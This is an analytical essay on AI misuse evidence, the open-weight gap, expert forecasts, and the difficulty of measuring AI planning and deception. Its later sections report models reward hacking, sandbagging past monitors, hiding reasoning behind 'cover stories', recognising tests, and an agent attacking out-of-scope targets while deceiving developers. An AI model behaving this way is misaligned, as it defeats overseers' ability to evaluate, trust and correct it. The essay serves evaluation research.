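Developers can delay misuse by keeping a model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) without human help, and gave it only to trusted organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

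Developers rely on filters, monitoring and account bans to limit misuse of models on general release. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside evidence is useful. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 would also help an agent develop exploits.

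Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable abuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, which involved copying a model's abilities, concerned Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This is consistent with restrictions working, but Fable 5 became public only in June, so criminals had less than three months to use it.

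A developer's restrictions on a closed model can delay misuse only until an equally capable open-weight model appears, because users can remove that model's safeguards and its developer cannot withdraw it. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is called the open-weight gap.

| Estimate | Skills compared | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
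| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The estimates come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Epoch AI, 2026), and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

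Open models appear to lag closed ones by about twice as long on cyber skills as on general ones, but cyber skills may not be harder to copy. The choice of models and tests may explain much of the difference. CAISI found a shorter lag on cyber tasks for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February 2026 on those tasks but one from December 2025 overall. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public benchmark, so the private figure may be a better guide to unfamiliar work.

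Long attacks may also take longer to copy than short ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow tasks but nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. One of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The larger gap would fit the view that planning improves more slowly than technical skill. But AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence, and it can't tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned poorly.

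The best open-weight model AISI had tested by July 2026 only matched closed models from February or earlier. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June, on the national security website Lawfare, that open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot. GLM-5.3 was public by mid-September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues consider the two comparable, but Lee and Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 matches the public frontier of roughly February to April, so it may still be slightly weaker than Mythos Preview.

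### Money, reach and older methods

Attackers who have a capable model can usually afford to run it. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers still have to find victims, get their attention, and collect and hide the money, which takes staff and organisation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concluded that AI-written content alone did not seem to decide how much engagement an operation got. The popularity of the accounts that posted it mattered more. In one romance scam, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait", targeted adverts on social media seemed to be a key source of engagement, and adverts cost money even when a model writes the messages.

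Reaching people is also a large part of the cost of political persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguished between people receiving a message and accepting it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports their estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. A campaign would welcome that saving of 25% to 52%, but it is small given how little a chatbot's text costs to generate.

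Many attackers don't need anything new. Sanabria (2026) points out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals want easy money and can still make it from security flaws that are years old. By September 2026 he had seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws, the kind that Mythos-class models help find. But he had seen criminals use AI to improve phishing messages and copy websites, and he expects them to adopt it quickly for whole attacks once it can carry them out reliably.

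### Persuasion outside studies

The order of events in political persuasion is almost the reverse of the romance-scam example.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI reports five covert influence operations that used its models; none gains a real audience |
| 2025 | A review of seven studies finds models about as persuasive as people on average |
| March 2026 | Leading models beat standard campaign adverts in survey experiments |
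| June 2026 | Models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers |
| November 2026 | US midterm elections pass with no measured effect of AI persuasion |

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported the March result. The June result comes from the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used models that were already on sale, so access caused no delay. Propagandists had started using AI about two years before anyone showed that it could beat experts, so the lag to the first attempted misuse is negative. The lag to the first proven effect on an election is more than five months and still growing.

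*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success at persuading people in studies does not carry over to the real world. US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts before the midterms. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. Polls had also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because Republicans might have done worse without the adverts. Unlike the chatbots in the trials, an advert also can't answer a voter's objections.

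Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a campaign texted 100,000 people at that reply rate, 1,700 people would reply. Even if the chatbot shifted support by 21 percentage points among everyone who replied, support among all 100,000 would change by less than 0.4 points. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it.

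### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The 21-point figure comes from the best test so far of whether a company could quietly influence the users of its chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They paid registered voters in three US states to use it for four weeks, so that the voters would come to know and trust it.

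The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end of the eight weeks, one of those two had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each user's view.

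Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The covert chatbot gained 1 percentage point for its side (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation gained 21 points.

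The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then put an economic news story and suggested topics on everyone's home screen, which nearly doubled the share, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. It came up in about 3.4% of conversations, even though participants were paid for at least ten conversations a week and the researchers had chosen a subject connected with everyday worries about work and money.

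Rarity explains only part of the tenfold difference, however. Being in the covert group raised people's chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't hear one, its effect on those who did was:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to be a weak form of persuasion. The median covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as people whose chats offered the fewest, but they did not change their minds any more than those people did.

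Timing exaggerates the difference somewhat. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many people in the covert group had heard their last argument weeks before being measured. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations fell to 0.101 within three weeks, and the political effects in Hackenburg's trial mostly disappeared within months. Some of the 21 points would probably have faded too.

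The experiment also tested deception, because it depended on people believing that their assistant was neutral. The deception only partly worked. Compared with people who used an ordinary chatbot, the covert group rated theirs as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might change more minds, but it would also be easier to catch.

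A determined company could do more than this, for example by training a model specifically to persuade or by feeding it biased sources. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, so the same method would probably work less well on abortion or immigration. The study had no human persuaders, so we can't infer from it whether a skilled person would have made better use of the same rare openings.

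### Cyber intrusion and fraud

In cyber intrusion, the misuse is much better documented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports a large espionage campaign that AI carried out almost entirely |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access to it |
| August 2026 | Suspected Chinese attackers reportedly use autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country |
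| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 is publicly available, without effective safeguards |
| October 2026 | Disclosures of serious software flaws surge |

The accounts of the two campaigns come from *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen. Booz Allen also tested models for the report and announced that a leading one could carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself. A lag can change by months, or even become negative, depending on how the capability is defined. If the November 2025 campaign counts as the first misuse of this capability, criminals or spies used it before Booz Allen tested for it. But that campaign doesn't count if the capability has to include working without any human decisions.

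The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report included state-linked groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. One group, whose methods resembled those of the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used phishing and account takeovers against Ukrainian government targets, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). CyberScoop (2026) summarises the report as evidence that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they show what some lone criminals can now do without indicating how many are doing it.

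The ability to build new exploits has a shorter track record. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and little had visibly changed. Within weeks, disclosures of serious flaws rose so sharply that people began talking about "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it.

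Disclosures report flaws rather than attacks, and many come from defenders who find a flaw and fix it. Published fixes can also create risks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Lambert notes that a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. This is another case where reaching victims matters as much as technical skill.

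The largest theft of the autumn is a poor example of AI misuse. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own. In his view, it was the only new element, and the rest of the attack needed no AI.

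If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence of how well models deceive. It does show what skilled people can do with older methods. For months, the thieves deceived a company that had strong reasons to be suspicious. None of the trials or games has tested a model on anything comparable.

It is harder to tell when criminals began using models for ordinary fraud. They already use them to write scam messages, and Anthropic's report includes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. But the report's section on scams and fraud is only four pages long, compared with 37 for cyber operations. This could mean that AI adds little to fraud, or that most AI-assisted fraud is too ordinary to include in a report on novel threats.

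Official fraud statistics can't easily show whether scammers used language models, because they rely largely on what victims report. An accounts clerk who pays a false invoice knows how much the company lost, but not whether a person or a model wrote the emails. Recorded losses may rise because of AI, but also because scam networks hired more people or more victims came forward.

### Why the record may be quiet

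If models are weaker than tests suggest, attackers should get poor results from AI even when they have victims, money and time. There is some reason to expect this in cyber intrusion, because AISI tests models on simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The evidence on persuasion only partly supports it. In Velez's experiment, a chatbot with someone's full attention was very persuasive, but one limited to passing remarks had little effect even on the people it reached.

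If the obstacles are money, reach and organisation, misuse should appear first among groups that already have them and spread quickly once others can get them easily. State-linked groups and established scam networks feature prominently in company reports, which fits this explanation, although companies probably also look hardest for those groups. The 1.7% reply rate fits it better, since the campaign had a capable persuader but hardly anyone to talk to. For political persuasion, this is the most convincing explanation of the delay.

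If misuse is going unseen, investigators should keep finding older cases, which should shrink the estimated lags. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that look the same whether or not the user is a criminal. This explanation is most plausible for fraud, because neither the developer nor the victim may ever learn that a model was involved.

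Open-weight models make the problem worse. A developer can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer, so criminals who switch to one no longer appear in its reports. Those reports could record fewer cases while misuse increases. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors send a public chatbot the same questions over time and compare the answers, which could reveal that the company had secretly biased it, but auditors can't do this with a fraudster's private copy.

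For exploit-building, it is too early to choose between these explanations. By early December 2026, GLM-5.3 had been available for only about three months. The Binance thieves spent months preparing, so a group that started planning a similar attack when GLM-5.3 came out might not have carried it out yet.

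## What expert panels, official reports and forecasters conclude

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI before they know why so little misuse has been recorded. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". One response is to ask experts what the evidence means and what will happen next, but over the past two years most of them have underestimated the models.

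### Official assessments of planning

The safety report, published in February 2026, listed "independently executing multi-day projects" among the things most experts agreed AI could not do, and concluded that "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible". Agents lost track of their progress, and a simple pop-up advert could derail a task. The best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes.

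This was a fair summary of the models of 2025, but its evidence dates from before December of that year, and even its projection was out of date within months. It projected that AI would handle software projects of several hours by 2027 or 2028. This assumed that AI could already complete 30-minute tasks with 80% success, and that this length would double every seven months. Counting from December 2025, the length would reach 3 hours 6 minutes in about June 2027. METR published that figure for Claude Mythos Preview about a year earlier, in May 2026, although METR changed its task suite in January, which may explain part of the difference.

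By November, public models were completing checkable tasks of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, about half the time. The claim that AI cannot do multi-day projects is therefore out of date for checkable software work. The claim about reliability is less outdated, since few employers would call a 50% success rate reliable.

Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet the threshold, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the extra speed must plausibly come from AI. Cotra thinks METR's findings at Anthropic show that the company has already crossed it. But the threshold concerns the pace of research, which can double while people still choose what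 to investigate.

### Official assessments of deception

The safety report treated persuading the public separately from misleading evaluators. It found that AI-generated content "can be as effective as human-written content" at changing beliefs in experiments. That finding has been too cautious since June, when models beat champion debaters in Hackenburg's trial. The report also found that real-world manipulation was documented but not widespread, which is still consistent with the evidence.

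According to the report, models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The article mentions early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. These signs show that models sometimes deceive, but not whether a skilled person would do it better.

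The report's most reassuring conclusion was that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) lists evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans among those abilities. Models have since improved at long tasks, so the conclusion is now less reassuring, even if they lie no better than they did in 2025. It is hard to know how much less reassuring, because METR's tasks don't involve planning against people who are trying to stop the system, as an escape would.

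### When forecasters expect AI to match professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives their answers from April and May.

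In one question, the institute asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster answered 2047.

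These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. The median expert's probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% (0.8 × 0.5) than to 50%. Experts put the 75% point at 2065, so by rough interpolation the overall probability doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

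The milestone also requires much more than matching skilled people at planning. A model could run companies better than most managers in 2035 and still miss the milestone because it was a mediocre translator. The date is almost irrelevant to deception. Few occupations pay people to deceive, so a model could become excellent at fraud without getting any closer to the milestone.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are more relevant to planning. In April the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview came out before the survey closed.

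The median expert also gave a 50% chance that models would reach eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.37 doublings, so even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, models would get there around the end of February 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply, or they had not yet taken in how fast it was going.

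The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach a different milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's expected date moved slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's original model used METR's coding horizons, so the model was no better evidence about planning than those horizons are.

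### What AI companies' employees expect

Anthropic's staff expect much faster AI progress than the US public does. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

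Of the two questions, the one about people's own jobs is closer to open-ended planning, since most jobs involve some of it. But Anthropic employs many programmers and researchers, whose work suits current models unusually well. A programmer and a café owner could both correctly predict how much of their own work AI will do and still give very different answers.

The two groups, 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, largely agreed about what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. According to the same summary, the researchers think the groups have had different experiences of AI. The survey offers some support for this, since 59% of staff reported that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The agreement about present abilities also counts against the idea that staff simply exaggerate,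 but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking about the future, where nobody can check the answers yet.

Evidence from employees about deception is more alarming but harder to assess. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources who described debates inside the two companies. One researcher told Mills that if developers keep making models smarter until they surpass people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is one person's conditional prediction, and Mills reports that internal models have not yet surpassed people in this way.

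Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models already sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, models are trying to deceive experts who are looking for deception and are much harder to fool than the participants in most persuasion trials. But researchers must have seen through the cover stories they know about, and she gives no figures for how often models behave this way.

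### How 18 months of forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts, including his own, against the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. His forecasts were usually more optimistic than average.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
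| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
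| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

The largest error was in mathematics. The estimate of 2054 is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came ten months later. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

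Todd blames two habits for his mistakes. He placed many forecasts halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, but the faster trend continued. He also thought about scores in percentage points, although steady progress may double a low score repeatedly. A score that rises from 2% to 4% gains only two points, but three more doublings would bring it to 32%.

A different set of forecasts gives a different impression of who was wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the "loudest" public predictions. It had settled five by August, and four were misses: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International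 Mathematical Olympiad. Bold claims attract attention, so a list of the loudest predictions will contain many that went too far. Grading predictions only as hits or misses also treats one that comes true six months late the same as one that never does.

### Why this record may not apply to planning and deception

The only prediction in the Ledger that came true was about a test with an answer key, and those that failed were mostly about broad competence or whole jobs. Five predictions are far too few to establish a pattern, but Todd's results fit this one fairly well. The largest surprises were in mathematics and programming, where models can train on checkable problems. Forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Such effects depend more on open-ended work, but they also depend on how quickly companies adopt AI, so their absence is weak evidence about ability.

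Revenue is also a poor measure of planning skill, because an agent that often fails can still be worth paying for. It is an even worse measure of deception, because OpenAI's revenue doesn't include the money that fraudsters steal with a model's help.

Still, models went from solving hard problems with known answers to having new insights far sooner than Todd predicted, which is a reason to doubt that the next skill will be different. But a new proof can still be checked, and moving on to work that can't be checked, where Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see the gap widening, could be harder.

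Another problem is that nobody can score many of the forecasts about deception, so forecasters have little chance to correct their mistakes. If someone had predicted in March 2025 that models would lie better than professional fraudsters by the end of 2026, Todd could not have marked the prediction right or wrong, because no trial has compared the two.

### What expert opinion adds and what biases it

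Experts can help interpret a test result whose implications are unclear. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would speed up, and how society would change, if certain hypothetical results occurred. Answers like these can show whether two people disagree about what models can do or about the consequences. The distinction matters because an experiment that settles what models can do won't resolve a disagreement about the consequences.

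Employees can also report on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Their jobs may bias them in either direction. An employee who owns shares in the company has a reason to believe in rapid progress, while a safety researcher may feel their work matters more if models are dangerous. Outsiders aren't neutral either. An academic who has spent years doubting language models may be reluctant to change their mind.

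Selection makes these biases harder to correct. People who talk to a reporter about unsafe models are probably more worried than colleagues who decline. Official panels rely on the same small community that produces the evidence. Cameron Jones, who ran Turing tests, helped write the safety report, as did Kapoor and Bommasani. Hackenburg reviewed it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave feedback. These people know the evidence well, but the report's agreement with their studies is not independent confirmation.

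A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Opinions change slowly. In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier that asked experts to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among the experts who answered both times, the average rating rose by only 0.2 points.

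The wording of a survey question has already led the Forecasting Research Institute to publicly correct one report. The earlier survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict how the panel would eventually choose among them. The institute first presented the answers as the chances of each scenario, but a panelist who expects 25% of colleagues to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that progress won't be rapid. The institute revised the report after criticism, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

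The AGI question similarly asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050.

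## Results that would show the gap has closed

No trial has yet compared how well a language model and a professional liar deceive the same wary people, or given a model and a professional the same vague goal for a month. Until someone runs such trials, much of the evidence about the hardest kinds of planning and deception will consist of models' failures, which are harder to interpret than successes.

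### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that carries out a six-week project well has shown that it can do such work, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have had a poor scaffold, too small a budget or testers who didn't know how to get its best work. The testers may also have used last year's model. Another possibility is that the model recognised the test and behaved differently, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

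Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to be capable or incapable of a task. Suppose also that, because of all these problems, a capable model would pass their test only 60% of the time, while an incapable one would pass 2% of the time, by luck or by cheating. If the model passes, the probability that it is capable rises from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02), or 97%. If it fails, the probability falls only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.98), or 29%. Better testing would make failures more informative. If a capable model passed 95% of the time, a failure would lower the probability to 5%.

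A larger token budget alone can greatly improve a model's performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI tests on simulated computer networks, in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so that score was a lower bound on what the model could do. GPT-5.5 also did better in long hacking exercises when its scaffold condensed earlier work and kept the important parts.

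A model's success counts as evidence that the gap has closed only after someone has checked how the model achieved it. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and removing them cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

### Models that recognise a test

When models can tell they are being tested, both good and bad results are harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that this awareness had already influenced some behavioural tests, and later figures suggest the problem has grown. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had models redo 54,218 coding tasks from its staff in a simulated workspace. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tested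 Astra for deception and sabotage, found signs of awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

One response is to check whether the result changes when cases with signs of test awareness are left out. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol in the simulated coding tasks. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, so awareness that the models put into words doesn't explain the improvement. This check misses cases where a model suspects a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

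An agent's behavior in a test may depend less on knowing that it is being tested than on guessing what the test is for. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how OpenAI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test substantially improved the results, and naming a false purpose made them substantially worse.

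That may explain why one added line made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat so much less in peralice's experiment, since the line revealed both that the task was a benchmark and what the benchmark was for. Similarly, a model that misreads the purpose of a planning test could look like a bad planner. For example, if it thinks the testers want caution, it may keep asking for permission and never finish.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it concluded that the model was probably not holding back, based partly on an AI review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Reviewing a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is doing, and Astra does so less reliably. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning,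 and that when instructed to underperform, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Astra can also do more without any written reasoning. None of this shows that Astra has underperformed without being told to, but if it did, testers would be less likely to find out than they were with GPT-5.

Comparing test results with real use can help show whether the gap has closed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits for hidden problems.

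### Why skilled deception is easiest to underestimate

Refusals, low stakes and short encounters already make skill at deception hard to measure. A model that deceives well could also, in principle, use that skill to pass itself off as a clumsy liar, so a low score is compatible with both poor and excellent deception. Planning alone doesn't pose this problem, because a good planner that lied badly would struggle to hide how well it plans.

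This argument could excuse any result, so it needs limits. OpenAI reports that when Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release, the model still answered almost everything correctly, so it can't have been hiding much. It showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, however, so it might not always show its full ability. A low score should leave more doubt about a model's skill at deception than about its skill at planning, but it shouldn't count as evidence of hidden skill.

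A test that AISI designed after agents had attacked real open-source projects gives better evidence that short games miss something. AISI gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulated world that seemed to include internet access. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. Among other things, it invented identities to deceive developers, and it made useful contributions to a project to earn trust before trying to get malicious code accepted, a slow approach that no hidden-role game rewards.

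With a clearer ban on internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs. The new wording changed how often the model engaged in deception, but presumably not how well it could deceive. The test can't show that the trick would work on people, because other language models played the developers. Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

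Even a well-run test may be too small. Suppose models win 60% of their games as the liar and skilled people win 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many games on each side:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 384 games per side. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more games, about 2,450 per side for four percentage points.

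With 35 model games and 28 human ones, as in the Mafia study, only a difference of about 35 points is reliably detectable:

2.8 × √(0.25/35 + 0.25/28) ≈ 0.35

These figures also assume that the games are independent. If each human liar plays 20 games, a few very good or very bad liars can distort the result. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between games by the same person, the study needs 2.9 times as many human games (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1,100 games from 56 people. Recruiting more liars is therefore usually better than having the same ones play more often.

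Finding no significant difference does not establish parity, because small studies often find none even when a real gap exists. If models and people each won half of those 35 and 28 games, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −25 to +25 points, so the models could be far worse than people or far better.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever claims parity. Before collecting data, researchers state a margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. They claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval, usually a 90% one, falls inside the margin. A one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, is enough to show that the gap has closed, because it rules out models being worse by more than the margin and allows them to be better. If models and people are equally good and win about half their games, a margin of 10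 percentage points requires about 310 games per side, and a margin of 5 requires about 1,240.

One comparison in the persuasion trials would pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points or more, although the researchers hadn't set it up as one. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short, slow messages, the interval for its lead over coached debaters ran from −1.7 to 1.6 points.

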